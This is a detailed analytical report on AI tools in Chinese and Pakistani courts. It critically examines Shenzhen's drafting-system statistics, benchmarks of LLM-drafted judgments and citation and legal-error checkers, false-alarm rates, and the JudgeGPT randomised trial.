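The 50% increase depends on the starting point. Zheng's figures imply 495 cases per judge in 2024. Newsgd reported nearly 600 that same year, based on over 700,000 cases a year and 1,173 judges. From 600, the increase to 744 is 24%. The two sources may be counting different things, such as cases received and cases closed.

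The first results after the launch have a similar problem. From July to September 2024, the courts closed 31% more civil and commercial cases than a year earlier. China Daily's *Judiciary embraces AI for efficiency* (2025) puts the monthly average per judge in these fields at 49 cases, up from 33 (a 48.5% increase). If both figures cover the same months, the number of judges must have fallen by about 12% (1.31 ÷ 1.485 = 0.88). Part of the increase per judge would then come from fewer judges sharing the work, or from a change in whom the court counts as a judge. Software may have let the courts manage with fewer judges, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

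The five-minute figure is the time it takes to get a document ready, which may not include checking it. If a judge used to spend an hour writing and now waits five minutes for a draft and spends thirty checking it, she saves 25 minutes rather than 55.

Only the fall in appeals bears on quality, and it is hard to interpret. The fact sheet gives neither the original rate nor the period of comparison. Fewer people may appeal because judgments have improved, or because the reasons given have become more persuasive, even for wrong decisions, as one would expect if Liu and Li are right. The system also helps mediators settle disputes, and parties who have settled rarely appeal. The share of appealed judgments that higher courts overturn would be more informative, but the court's figures include neither that share nor an error rate for the drafts.

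Courts in Hainan province make similar claims. Their system extracts key facts using a knowledge graph and other methods, and helps to draft judgments from previous rulings. The Blavatnik School reports that judgments now take over 50% less time, written judgments 70% less and procedural documents up to 90% less. It does not explain how the first two categories differ, what the courts measured or whether the figures include time spent checking the drafts. A 90% saving on a standard summons would be much less impressive than a 70% saving on a contested judgment, because software could fill in a summons from a template long before LLMs.

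Researchers could evaluate the system better by comparing Shenzhen with other cities. A comparison within Shenzhen would no longer work well, because judges there were already using the system in 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases by late 2024, and the remaining cases are probably unusual. In *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness*, Lou (2025) used a method of this kind, called difference-in-differences, to study automatic transcription and trials without a clerk in Chinese courts. It compares the change in courts that adopt a tool with the change over the same period in courts that do not. If cases per judge rose by 50% in the first group and 20% in the second, the tool's estimated effect would be 30 percentage points, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

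Lou found efficiency gains from tools that record what people say, so it is quite credible in general that software saves Chinese courts time. Those tools do not write a judge's reasons, however. The expansion to dozens of cities is a good opportunity to study drafting tools in the same way, especially if the cities start at different times. Starting them in random order would be better still, and researchers have shown in Pakistan that a randomised trial with judges is feasible.

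### Three cases every working day

A judge with 250 working days a year has to finish just under three cases a day to reach 744. The table is based on two assumptions that don't come from the court. The first is that a judge works eight hours a day, or 2,000 hours a year, with nothing subtracted for meetings, training or leave. The second, used only in the last column, is that she spends a tenth of her time checking drafts.

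| Court and year | Cases per judge | Minutes per case for all work | Minutes for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong average, 2025 | 483 | 248 | 25 |
| Shenzhen, 2024 | 495 | 242 | 24 |
| Shenzhen, 2025 | 744 | 161 | 16 |

In those 161 minutes the judge has to read the file, hold the hearing, decide the case, and check and sign the judgment. If she worked ten-hour days, she would have 202 minutes, still less than in 2024.

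The time available per case fell by 81 minutes from 2024 to 2025. If each case involves one document and the software saves 55 minutes on it, that saving explains about two thirds of the fall. The other 26 minutes could be explained by faster reading of files, shorter hearings, longer working days or less checking. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

Lijo's model of checking can be used to estimate roughly how many more errors would be missed with less checking. If finding an error in a judgment takes 15 minutes on average, cutting the check from 24 to 16 minutes lowers the share of errors caught from 80% to 66%. The drafts would then have to contain about 40% fewer errors to keep the number missed the same. They may well do so, but nobody can tell without an error rate.

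An average can also make the situation look worse than it is. Many civil cases are routine, such as undisputed credit card debts, and a judge who handles these in half an hour has more time for difficult ones. Assistants may also do some of the checking. *AI technologies integrate into Chinese people's daily lives at an accelerating pace* (Leng, 2025) describes a civil case in Hangzhou that reached a verdict after a 20-minute hearing. An LLM drafted the judgment, and the judge reviewed it, signed it and emailed it to the parties. This may be adequate for a simple debt, but simple cases can be hard to recognise. The loan dispute looks like one until someone asks about the 30,000 yuan.

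### The judge's responsibility and the court's records

Zhao Juhua, president of the Shenzhen court, told Xinhua that "judicial responsibility rests with the human judge", who reviews and modifies what the software produces and makes the ruling. National policy takes the same position. But whether a judge's review works depends partly on the court, which chooses the software and oversees its judges' caseloads. If a judge signs a flawed draft because her caseload left only a few minutes to review it, the court shares the practical responsibility, even though only her name is on the judgment.

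Zhao responds to concerns about accountability by saying that the system makes the process traceable and establishes clear accountability for supervision. The guidelines require a complete log of the agents' actions and a record of how decisions were made. If a judgment turns out to be wrong, these records could show whether the software lost the bank transfer or the judge saw it and dismissed it. This is an advantage over a paper file, which rarely shows how a judge or clerk arrived at a particular sentence in the judgment.

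However, a record that the judge pressed "confirm" does not show that she read the text. It also matters who can see the records. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) compares Chinese courts with courts in the United States, Britain and Australia. It finds that transparency in the common law countries is meant to let the parties contest what happened, whereas in China it makes the process visible to supervisory authorities. The paper finds a similar difference in what reliability means, with Chinese courts focusing on the performance of the system as a whole rather than on accuracy in the individual case. Zhao's reply fits this description. A supervisor who reads the log can discipline a careless judge, but the borrower has to decide whether to appeal without knowing that the software left out his payment.

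The court could use the same logs to answer many of the open questions about its system. They should show how long judges take to sign a draft after receiving it, and how many drafts they sign unchanged. A judge who signs a ten-page judgment after two minutes has not checked it, even if the system records that she confirmed it. The court could also use the logs to test Liu and Li's argument on far more cases than any experiment could, by counting how often judges change the outcome after reading the drafted reasons and comparing that with the rate among judges who write their own.

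## Tests of how accurately models draft judgments

The Shenzhen court has not published an error rate for its drafts, but researchers have measured how well LLMs do similar work. They take a real judgment, remove the court's reasoning and ruling, have a model write both from the rest, and compare the result with the original. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) did this with 3,462 Chinese judgments from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 1,650 were civil, 1,022 criminal and 790 administrative (challenges to decisions by public authorities).

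Hu and colleagues tested seven general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and two models trained specifically for Chinese law. Each model received the heading of the judgment, the parties' claims or the charges, and the facts as the court had found them. The models had to choose the outcome as well as justify it, so the task was in one respect harder than the one in Shenzhen, where the judge chooses the outcome. Rare types of case made up a larger share of the test than of the published judgments, so the scores don't measure how well the models would perform on an ordinary court's workload.

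### Scoring a draft

Older tests often measured how closely a draft resembled the original text, which can give a high score to a draft that describes the wrong crime. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the real judgment concerned a man who entered a home and stole property worth 1,010,674 yuan. In the comparison text, he obtained a million yuan by fraud, which is a different crime under a different article. Because both texts consist largely of stock legal phrases, a standard measure of shared wording scored the comparison text 0.70 out of 1, and a measure of similar meaning scored it 0.91. Hu and colleagues' own measures gave it an average of 0.125.

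Their method has an LLM pick out the charges, citations and amounts from each draft. Fixed formulas then turn these into scores. For lists, such as the articles a judgment cites, they use the F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing items:

F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (2 × matches + wrong items + missing items)

Suppose a court cited five articles in a theft case, and the draft cites four, three of which match. The draft has one wrong article and is missing two. Each match counts twice in the score, which is therefore 6 ÷ (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67.

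For amounts of money and lengths of sentences, the score depends on the relative difference:

similarity = 1 − (difference ÷ larger amount)

If the court imposed a fine of 10,000 yuan and the draft lists 6,000, the score is 1 − (4,000 ÷ 10,000), or 0.6. A draft that leaves out the fine scores 0.

An average similarity of 0.6 could mean that every fine is off by 40%, or that six in ten are exact and the rest are missing. A judge would much prefer the second case, because a missing fine is easy to notice. The formula also leaves out legal thresholds. In the Keller case, a draft that valued the phone at 650 euros instead of 480 would score 0.74, even though the error turns the theft into a more serious offence.

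### Reliable charges and unreliable amounts

Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest average in all three types of case, though in administrative cases it beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only 0.001. The other rows of the table show the best score among the nine models on each measure.

| What the draft has to get right | Criminal | Civil | Administrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.977 | – | – |
| Whether any mitigating circumstance applies | 0.974 | – | – |
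| Disputed issues | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.807 |
| Whether the claim succeeds | – | 0.828 | 0.852 |
| Non-monetary orders about an authority's decision | – | – | 0.796 |
| Main punishment, such as the prison term | 0.786 | – | – |
| Reasoning | 0.758 | 0.722 | 0.735 |
| Whether the defendant is legally a repeat offender | 0.753 | – | – |
| Articles cited | 0.746 | 0.595 | 0.578 |
| Payments | – | 0.758 | 0.441 |
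| Fine | 0.611 | – | – |
| Average of the best model overall | 0.801 | 0.730 | 0.677 |

The score for charges is less impressive than it looks, because the models had already seen the prosecution's charges and could do well by repeating them. However, small models in another test reached 0.96 from the facts alone, so choosing the charge is probably easy anyway once a court has written up its findings. The facts rarely determine a fine as precisely as they determine the charge.

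Scores for citations in civil cases varied widely between models, with Gemini at 0.595, DeepSeek-R1 at 0.232 and Qwen3-Max at 0.216. One possible reason, which Hu and colleagues do not examine, is that China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in January 2021, in the middle of the period the test covers. A model that cites the Code in a contract dispute from 2019 is citing a law that was not yet in force. A reviewer who looks up the article will find that it exists and supports the argument, and may not think to check the date.

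A draft with the right charge and the wrong fine is hard to review for a similar reason. A judge can compare the charge with the facts in seconds and will nearly always find it correct. That gives her good reason to trust the tool, but only for the easiest part of its work. To check a fine of 6,000 yuan, she in effect has to set it again, using the value of the goods, the mitigating circumstances, the legal range and the fines in similar cases. She can't spot a wrong fine just by reading the draft, because 6,000 and 10,000 yuan may both be lawful.

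If the drafted figure also anchors the judge, nobody will record the effect as an error. As a simple precaution, the software could leave the amount blank until she has entered her own. Shenzhen's rule that the judge decides the outcome first has the same advantage when judges follow it.

The low score for administrative payments may also come from drafts that wrongly reject a claim for compensation, because these order no payment and so score 0 for the amount. Hu and colleagues do not report how much of the shortfall comes from missing payments and how much from miscalculated ones.

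*JurisBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Chinese traffic accident cases and counted an item of compensation as correct only if it came within 10% of the court's figure. On the simplest cases, the best model scored 0.820, so roughly one item in five was off by more than 10%, even though the models were given the court's own reasoning. The best score for naming the correct appeal court was 0.684. Fixed rules determine that court, so a template linked to a table of courts would be a better tool for this line of the judgment.

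### Errors that cost nothing

Hu and colleagues' scoring rules, which they publish in full, miss some errors. A draft that imposes a year in prison gets full marks for the punishment even if the court suspended that sentence. A death sentence with a reprieve counts as the same punishment as one without. If a draft fines a defendant whom the court did not fine, the error does not affect the score for fines. The same applies if a draft orders a payment from someone who owed nothing.

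The score for mitigating circumstances depends only on whether the draft recognises at least one for each defendant. If Martin Keller had confessed, a draft could mention his confession, leave out that he returned the phone, and still get full credit. The score of 0.974 is therefore no evidence that models avoid such omissions.

These gaps are understandable in a comparison of models, because every model benefits from them. They matter more to a court that wants to know how many of its drafts contain a serious error. The court would need the share of drafts in which the charge, sentence, amounts and parties are all correct, which can't be calculated from an average of separate scores.

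### Retrieval and legal training

The models in *ChJGBench* had to recall the law from their training. Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *JuDGE* whether retrieval improves drafts of criminal judgments. They used 2,004 cases to train small general and legal models and 501 to test them. In the version with retrieval, two general models, each in two sizes, also received two similar cases and the ten articles of law that a search program ranked highest.

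The gains from retrieval were small and uneven. For the larger of the two chat models, the score for charges rose from 0.952 to 0.961 and the score for prison terms from 0.660 to 0.680, while the scores for fines and citations hardly changed. For the smaller model without chat training, the citation score rose from 0.667 to 0.719. But for the larger model without chat training, the score for charges fell from 0.966 to 0.943, although Su and colleagues write that retrieval "consistently" gave the best results on charges.

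The search results explain part of this. The ten articles that the search returned included 83% of those the court had cited, but about two thirds of the ten were irrelevant. With retrieval, the larger chat model omitted fewer of the right articles but cited more wrong ones. These wrong articles are as hard to spot as the ones that models chose with the knowledge graph.

Training a model on legal texts does not reliably improve its drafting either. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, LegalOne, a small legal model, tied for second place in criminal cases with an average of 0.776. Its average was only 0.657 in civil cases and 0.572 in administrative cases, well behind the best general models. The other legal model came last in all three types of case. In *CaseGen*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested two further legal models on four drafting tasks, and they took the bottom two places in each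 task.

Su and colleagues found that Hanfei, a legal model, scored 0.865 for charges without examples in its instructions but only 0.112 with them. The legal models often copied parts of the examples and neglected the facts of the case. In a court, this could put one defendant's conduct into another's judgment. Hanfei scored 0.935 after training on the drafting task itself.

The legal models in these comparisons were also smaller or built on older general models, so the results don't prove that legal training is useless. One of them, LexiLaw, could read only 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, while a full case in *CaseGen* averages over 5,000 characters. LegalOne, with 8 billion parameters, outscored Llama 3.1, a general model with 405 billion, in all three types of case. A fair test would compare versions of the same model with and without legal training. Without such a test, a court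 has no reason to assume that a product sold as a legal LLM drafts better than a leading general one.

### What expert readers thought

Li and colleagues also had three experts who had passed China's national legal qualification examination rate 600 texts from three models on a scale of 1 to 10. The experts did not know which model had written each text. The texts covered 50 cases and four tasks: a defence statement, the facts, the reasoning and the ruling. The average scores for each model on each task ranged from 4.16 to 6.02. Only one of these twelve averages reached 6, which Li and colleagues treat as the minimum acceptable standard.

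The three models date from 2024, so their marks are out of date. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, scoring between 0.43 and 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They often disagreed on how good a draft was even with the original judgment beside them, so one reviewer's approval in a court is fairly unreliable evidence of a draft's quality.

Expert reading is expensive, so Li and colleagues scored most drafts with another LLM, GPT-4o. They report a rank correlation of 0.75 between its scores and the experts'. Ranking just the three models by their published average scores on each of the four tasks, then averaging the four correlations, gives exactly the same figure. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o can roughly rank three models, but not whether it can distinguish a sound draft from a flawed one, which a court would need to know.

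### What the scores leave out

The main drafting tests, like the test of the knowledge graph for China's Criminal Law, begin after the court has established the facts. *CaseGen* comes closer to real casework because one of its tasks is to write the facts from the evidence. But published judgments usually list the evidence without its contents, so legal experts reconstructed the contents to match the judgment and left out anything uncertain or possibly false. The models therefore had to deal with disagreements between the parties, but not with false evidence such as a forged receipt.

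Most of these tests also give the model correct material at every step. In a second experiment, Chen, Li and colleagues had two models work from their own earlier answers. About half of Gemini's first failures came in identifying the disputed issues, before it had written any reasoning. Even with correct material, the best model's overall success rate in *JurisBench* was 7.9%. That number is hard to interpret because it is the product of the average scores on nine steps, and some of those scores measure similarity rather than success. The second experiment does support the more modest conclusion that good results on separate steps overstate how well a model handles a whole case.

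Agreement with the original judgment is also an imperfect measure of quality because the original may be wrong. The Pudong charging tool had the same problem. Su and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by keeping only judgments that two law students both found sound. One test in *AppellateGen* (2026) instead checks whether a model can predict that a higher court will reverse a decision.

The scores can also be too harsh, because Hu and colleagues' rules don't give a full match to a different line of reasoning, even if it is plausible and leads to the same result. Their results also don't include a score for human judges, which makes the models' scores hard to interpret. A model that scored 0.611 on fines would be close to human performance if a second judge, given the same facts, would score 0.65 against the first, but far behind if the second judge would score 0.9.

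The models may also have been trained on some of the judgments used to test them. *ChJGBench*, *JuDGE*, *CaseGen* and *JurisBench* all take their cases from China Judgments Online, a public database, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this overlap. The models scored poorly on fines, which suggests that they had not memorised many judgments word for word, since they would then have reproduced the exact amounts. A court could reduce this risk by testing models on judgments it has not yet published.

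All the models tested are older than those of autumn 2026, and newer ones will probably do better. Progress on amounts may be slower than on other measures. Su and colleagues' best score for fines was 0.553, from a small model they had trained on the task. By the same formula, the best of Hu and colleagues' much larger models scored 0.611 on a different set of cases.

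## Machine proofreading of judgments

Some mistakes in a judgment are much easier for proofreading software to find than others, as the invented theft case shows.

| What the software checks | Possible error in the Keller judgment | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|
| Format and spelling | "Kel1er", or no section on the right to appeal | A dictionary and a template |
| Consistency of names, dates and sums | Martin takes the phone on page 1, Jonas on page 3 | Comparing parts of the text, then checking the file |
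| Whether a citation exists | A precedent that no court ever decided | A search in a complete database |
| Whether a citation supports the point | A real precedent on robbery, cited on the effect of returning stolen goods | Reading the precedent |
| Whether the court applied the law correctly | The more serious offence for a phone worth 480 euros | Partly fixed rules, partly legal judgment |

Fixed rules are enough to check format, spelling and arithmetic. They can also detect when two paragraphs name different people as the thief, but someone has to check the case file to find out which name is right. Deciding whether a real precedent supports a point requires reading it and applying legal judgment.

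Automated checks can catch only some errors in applying the law. A rule can compare a prison term with the legal maximum, but it can't determine how much leniency Martin Keller deserves for returning the phone. Even simple checks rely on the facts stated in the judgment. If the text puts the phone's value at 650 euros, a conviction for the more serious offence passes the check, even if that figure is wrong.

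### Citation checkers

Invented citations have already appeared in court orders, and better drafting models may not solve the problem. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The best models from mid-2024 got 1.2% of case citations wrong, because either the case did not exist or the name belonged to another case. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, got 6.6% wrong.

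The three Princeton researchers also tested how well AI can find such errors by planting them in excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed with American federal appeal courts before LLMs were in common use. Some altered citations pointed to a case that did not exist, or combined the name of one case with the reference for another. Others had a wrong page number, a changed quotation or a false account of what the court decided. The models could search legal databases and the web, and had up to 30 steps to check each excerpt.

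GPT-5 found 84% of the errors with search tools and 58% without them. But only 41% of its alerts were correct, even though half the excerpts from briefs contained a planted error. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, running on the newer model Opus 4.8, was right in 76% of its alerts but found only 63% of the errors. GPT-5 also flagged some citation errors that the lawyers had made, so some of its alerts about unaltered text were correct.

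Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors for GPT-5 to find. It found 53% of them, compared with 83% of the false accounts and 95% of the changed quotations. This was partly because about a fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which for many cases are available only in commercial databases. The free database they used was also incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of 132 genuine citations missing from the database, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25%.

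Even checking that a case exists is simple only where the public has access to a complete database. Liu and colleagues point to Canada, where a free database covers nearly all court judgments since 2001.

Better access would not help with citations that point to a real case but don't support the claim. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the claim. Verma created the errors by altering real citations. In court opinions, the models caught 95–100% of citations changed to a random case, 74–93% of those changed to a different case mentioned nearby, and only 37–61% of those with the right case but the wrong page. They tended to accept a page because it dealt with the same topic.

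A wrong page number can be harmless, and some of the altered citations may still have been adequate. Three legal analysts agreed with the test's labels for court opinions only 88% of the time. Still, a model that accepts any page on the right topic will probably also accept a precedent on the return of stolen goods that reaches the opposite conclusion. Telling the models to verify the cited page raised the share of these errors they caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but it also caused more false alarms.

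### Errors in applying the law

*AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find legal errors in Chinese criminal judgments. One of the researchers works for the Beijing procuratorate. Chinese prosecutors can review final judgments and ask for a retrial, so they are likely users of such software.

The dataset contains 8,700 judgments, some sound and some with one of six kinds of planted error. An altered judgment may convict the defendant of the wrong crime or leave out one of several crimes. It may impose a prison term outside the legal range or ignore a circumstance that should have affected the term. It may also impose a fine outside a fixed range, or outside a range that depends on the sum of money involved. In one example, a drunk taxi driver became violent during a blood test. The court convicted him of dangerous driving and obstructing officials, but the altered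 version leaves out the obstruction.

Fourteen models were tested on detecting whether each judgment contained an error. Separate tasks tested whether they could identify the type of error and, when given the type, produce the correct charge, prison term or fine. The table shows the accuracy of five models.

| Model | Detecting an error | Naming its type | Correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3% | 93.9% | 72.6% |
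| Qwen3-Max | 92.0% | 94.8% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4% | 89.4% | 50.9% |
| Farui-Plus, a legal model | 48.1% | 66.4% | 52.7% |
| LawLLM-7B, a legal model | 26.3% | 39.9% | 31.3% |

Even the best model got about a quarter of its corrections wrong, although it was told that the judgment contained an error and what type to look for. Software that flags a passage for a judge is therefore much safer than software that rewrites it. As in the drafting tests, the models did poorly on fines, especially those that depend on the sum involved.

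Li and colleagues also compared Qwen3-Max with human annotators on 150 judgments. They report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer. On detection, people scored 49.5 out of 100 and the model 48.5. If all 150 judgments contained errors, as seems likely, the F1 score for "no error" is zero and even a perfect checker would get only 50. People would then have found 147 of the errors and the model 141. People had a much clearer lead in correcting the errors, scoring 70.1 against the model's 53.8.

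This does not show that a busy judge would find 98% of errors. Three graduate students prepared the dataset, and if they also took the test, they knew what kinds of error to expect. The participants also knew they were looking for errors, whereas a judge signing a draft is usually trying to finish a case.

A court needs to know both what share of faulty judgments a model flags and what share of sound ones it flags by mistake, but the accuracy figures for the full dataset combine the two rates. Both can be estimated from the other averages that Li and colleagues publish. These averages imply that about four fifths of the judgments were faulty, so a program that called every judgment faulty would have been about 80% accurate. The averages alone would also fit a dataset in which about four fifths of the judgments were sound, but Qwen3-Max's result on the 150 faulty judgments fits that much less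 well.

By this estimate, Qwen3-Max caught about 94% of the faulty judgments and wrongly flagged 14% of the sound ones. Kimi-K2-Thinking caught 98% but wrongly flagged 29%. LawLLM-7B scored so badly because it approved almost everything and caught only about 8% of the faulty judgments.

Real errors are probably harder to find than the planted ones. One alteration raised a prison term from six months to four years and seven months. Another changed a fine from 50,000 yuan to 9,077 yuan, an amount that few judges would choose. Some alterations used text from other cases, which left further clues. For example, the altered judgment against the taxi driver revokes a probation that the original does not mention.

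The unaltered judgments are not necessarily correct either. In one published example, the original judgment convicts a man of contract fraud under Article 244 of the Criminal Law, which covers forced labour. Contract fraud is Article 224. The wrong number came from either the court or the dataset, and a good proofreader should flag it. But the test treats the original as correct, and its instructions tell the models to concentrate on the charge, prison term and fine.

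### Why most alerts can be false

Most judgments in a real court are presumably sound, unlike those in the test. Suppose 20 of a court's 1,000 judgments contain an error, and a checker correctly classifies 90% of both the faulty and the sound judgments. It would flag 18 of the faulty judgments, but also 98 of the 980 sound ones.

share of alerts that are real = errors found ÷ (errors found + false alarms) = 18 ÷ 116 = 0.16

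Only about 16% of the alerts identify real errors, although the checker is "90% accurate". The next table applies the two studies' rates to the same 20 errors in 1,000. The rows on errors of law use the estimates above. The rows on wrong pages use Verma's results for court opinions and count citations rather than judgments.

| Checker | Errors found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
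|---|---|---|---|
| Invented 90% checker | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Qwen3-Max, errors of law | 19 | 137 | 12% |
| GPT-5.1, errors of law | 17 | 152 | 10% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, errors of law | 20 | 287 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, wrong pages | 7 | 40 | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, wrong pages | 12 | 128 | 9% |
| GPT-4o, wrong pages | 12 | 342 | 3% |

Kimi-K2-Thinking had the highest accuracy in *AR-BENCH* because most of the judgments were faulty and it flagged nearly all of them. In a court with few errors, it would produce twice as many false alarms as Qwen3-Max and find about one more error.

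The best way to make alerts more credible is to reduce false alarms. If the hypothetical checker found 99% of errors instead of 90%, the share of real alerts would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it still found 90% of errors but wrongly flagged 1% of sound judgments instead of 10%, the share would rise to 65%.

A checker can be worth using even if only 16% of its alerts are real. At three minutes per alert, a clerk could go through all 116 in under six hours and would find an error about every 19 minutes. Rereading 1,000 judgments would take far longer. But about five out of six alerts are false, so the clerk learns to expect nothing wrong, and it becomes tempting to dismiss alerts without opening the file. If the clerk dismisses half of the real alerts this way, the court corrects 9 errors instead of 18.

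Of the 884 judgments without an alert, only two contain an error of the kind the program looks for, so the lack of an alert is quite reassuring on that point. But it is no evidence about anything the program does not check, such as whether the phone's value matches the police form. A judge who takes it to mean that the whole judgment is correct risks an error of omission.

Suppose the same 1,000 judgments contain 30 other errors that the program can't detect. Without the program, reviewers who catch 70% of all 50 errors leave 15 in the signed judgments. With the program, they correct the 18 errors it finds, but then skim the judgments and catch only 20% of the other 32. About 26 errors remain, so the court is worse off, even though the program worked as designed and the reviewers acted on every real alert.

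Courts could reduce both problems by changing how the software presents its results. It could show alerts from fixed rules separately, because a sum that doesn't add up is nearly always a real mistake, while a legal argument flagged as doubtful often isn't. When the software raises no alerts on a judgment, it could list what it did not check.

### Error correction in China's courts

The Supreme People's Court has a national network of court software that includes a proofreading function. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe the network in *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems*. Theirs is an insider account, as Xu Jianfeng was the director of the court's information centre. The paper lists "intelligent error correction for judicial documents" among the aids for judges, alongside recommendations of statutes and similar cases. It also proposes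 65 indicators for evaluating such systems, but does not report how many errors the proofreader finds or how often it flags correct text.

Stephen Chen reported on this work in the South China Morning Post article *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, writing that the system "alters perceived human errors, if any, in a verdict". This is a stronger claim than the paper's. If software suggests a correction, the judge decides whether to make it, but if software alters the text itself, a judge may sign wording she has never read. Chen also wrote that AI had cut a judge's average workload by over a third, whereas Xu and colleagues claim a reduction of more than 30% in clerical work.

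The Decoder, citing the newspaper, reported that a Supreme People's Court rule requires judges to follow the AI's advice or explain in writing why they reject it. The explanation becomes part of the case documents. Xu and colleagues describe no such duty, nor any duty to consult the AI.

The Supreme People's Court's December 2022 policy also makes such a rule doubtful. *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* calls for the "in-depth integration" of AI with judicial work. But according to CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster, the court gave AI only an auxiliary role, with no decision-making function. Some courts may have required written explanations, but the evidence does not establish a national rule.

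### The price of disagreeing with the software

A duty to explain would be easy to build into court software, so its effects matter even if no national rule requires it. It would probably apply to deviation warnings, which alert a judge that a ruling departs from those in similar cases. If thieves in cases like Martin Keller's usually get four months and the judge wants to impose ten, the software would warn her and ask for a reason.

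There is a good case for asking judges to give their reasons. A judge who dislikes a defendant, or has taken a bribe, would have to invent a reason that a higher court could examine. An honest judge might notice that she had overlooked the returned phone. In Liu's experiments with Chinese judges, having to write down reasons before deciding reduced the influence of irrelevant feelings. The judge could still impose ten months if she had good grounds.

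However, the duty applies only when she disagrees. She can accept the warning with one click, but to reject it she must write an explanation that her superiors may read. These explanations need not take long. If the software flagged 11.6% of judgments, as in the invented example, a Shenzhen judge with 744 cases a year would get about 86 alerts. Explaining her disagreement with all of them, at ten minutes each, would take about 14 hours a year. She may worry more about getting a reputation for overruling the system.

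Under such a duty, the 98 false alarms could introduce errors as well as waste time. If judges gave in to one in five of them, each time changing a sound judgment into a faulty one, they would create about 20 errors, more than the 18 the checker found.

Deviation warnings are also harder to assess than warnings about legal errors, because an unusual sentence may be right for an unusual case. If judges usually give in to the warnings, the range of sentences in the database of similar cases will narrow as their new rulings are added, and the software will treat more rulings as deviations.

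A court could make the duty fairer by asking the judge for a short reason whether she accepts or rejects a warning, so that accepting it is no longer easier. The strength of the duty should also depend on the type of warning. A fixed rule can establish that a prison term exceeds the legal maximum, and the judge should then have to correct the term or point out the program's mistake. If a term is merely unusual, her reasons belong in the judgment itself, where the defendant can read and challenge them.

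## Pakistan's randomised trial of an AI assistant for judges

The Shenzhen court reported faster work but had no control group. Researchers in Pakistan ran a stronger test by randomly choosing which judges got an AI assistant. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and a backlog of 2.26 million cases.

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe building the assistant, JudgeGPT, with Pakistan's judiciary and testing it with 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts. They estimate that a district with a median share of trained judges resolved 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total, though this estimate is less certain than it looks. They also found no sign that quality fell, but their measures of quality would miss most legal errors.

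### How JudgeGPT works

JudgeGPT is a chatbot that combines OpenAI's GPT-4 models with retrieval-augmented generation. Its database holds 943 statutes and 128,292 court rulings from 1900 to 2024, which the researchers split into passages of about 1,000 tokens. When a judge asks a question, the program searches for passages with matching keywords and gives the model the question and the ten best matches. Footnotes in the answer link to these passages. Hidden instructions tell the model to cite only cases the search supplied.

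This should make invented cases rarer, but the model can still misread a passage or fill a gap from its training. A keyword search for "returned stolen goods" can miss a ruling that uses the word "restitution". A search can also return a passage containing a lawyer's argument but not the court's rejection of it a page later. Mehmood and colleagues report no test of how often JudgeGPT's answers are correct.

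### Who received what, and when

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training, first wave | 487 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work | March 2024 |
| Targeted training, second wave | 492 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work | September 2024 |
| Targeted training, third wave | 218 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in court work | February 2025 |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | February 2025 |
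| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | February 2025 |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT and learned to check its answers against the sources. The generic course covered subjects such as legal search tools and bias in AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

The trial's design changed after the first random assignment. According to *Update Document April 2024 Re-randomization*, a file in the trial's public registry, the researchers first randomly assigned 980 judges in February 2024 and planned to use 492 of them as a control group until November. Those 492 judges became the second wave, and the final control group started only in 2025.

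Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of the assistant. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who received it had sent over 200 prompts each on average, compared with fewer than 50 for those with generic training. Use later fell across the whole group, from 692 active accounts out of 1,326 in March 2025 to 234 out of 1,531 in May 2026. Some judges may have switched to newer chatbots.

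In a survey about three months after the courses, 55% of judges in the control group said they used AI at least once or twice a week in their judicial work. Targeted training raised this share by 13 percentage points. Pakistani judges had already used ChatGPT informally, for instance in a juvenile bail matter in 2023 (Blavatnik School of Government, *AI Integration in Pakistan's Criminal Justice System*, 2026). The trial therefore compares judges who have JudgeGPT with judges who often use something similar, which could hide both JudgeGPT's benefits and its harms.

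### From individual judges to whole districts

Pakistan's court statistics count resolved cases by district and year, so they don't show how many cases each judge resolved. Mehmood and colleagues therefore calculated how much of each district's bench had received the tool and the targeted course early:

exposure = first-wave judges in the district ÷ all judges serving there in 2023

They then used difference-in-differences, as Lou did for Chinese courts, to test whether resolved cases rose more from 2021–2023 to 2024 in districts with higher exposure. They estimate that a district with an exposure of 1, where every judge belonged to the first wave, resolved 9,239 additional cases a year. At the median exposure of 0.2, the estimate is about 1,848 additional cases a year.

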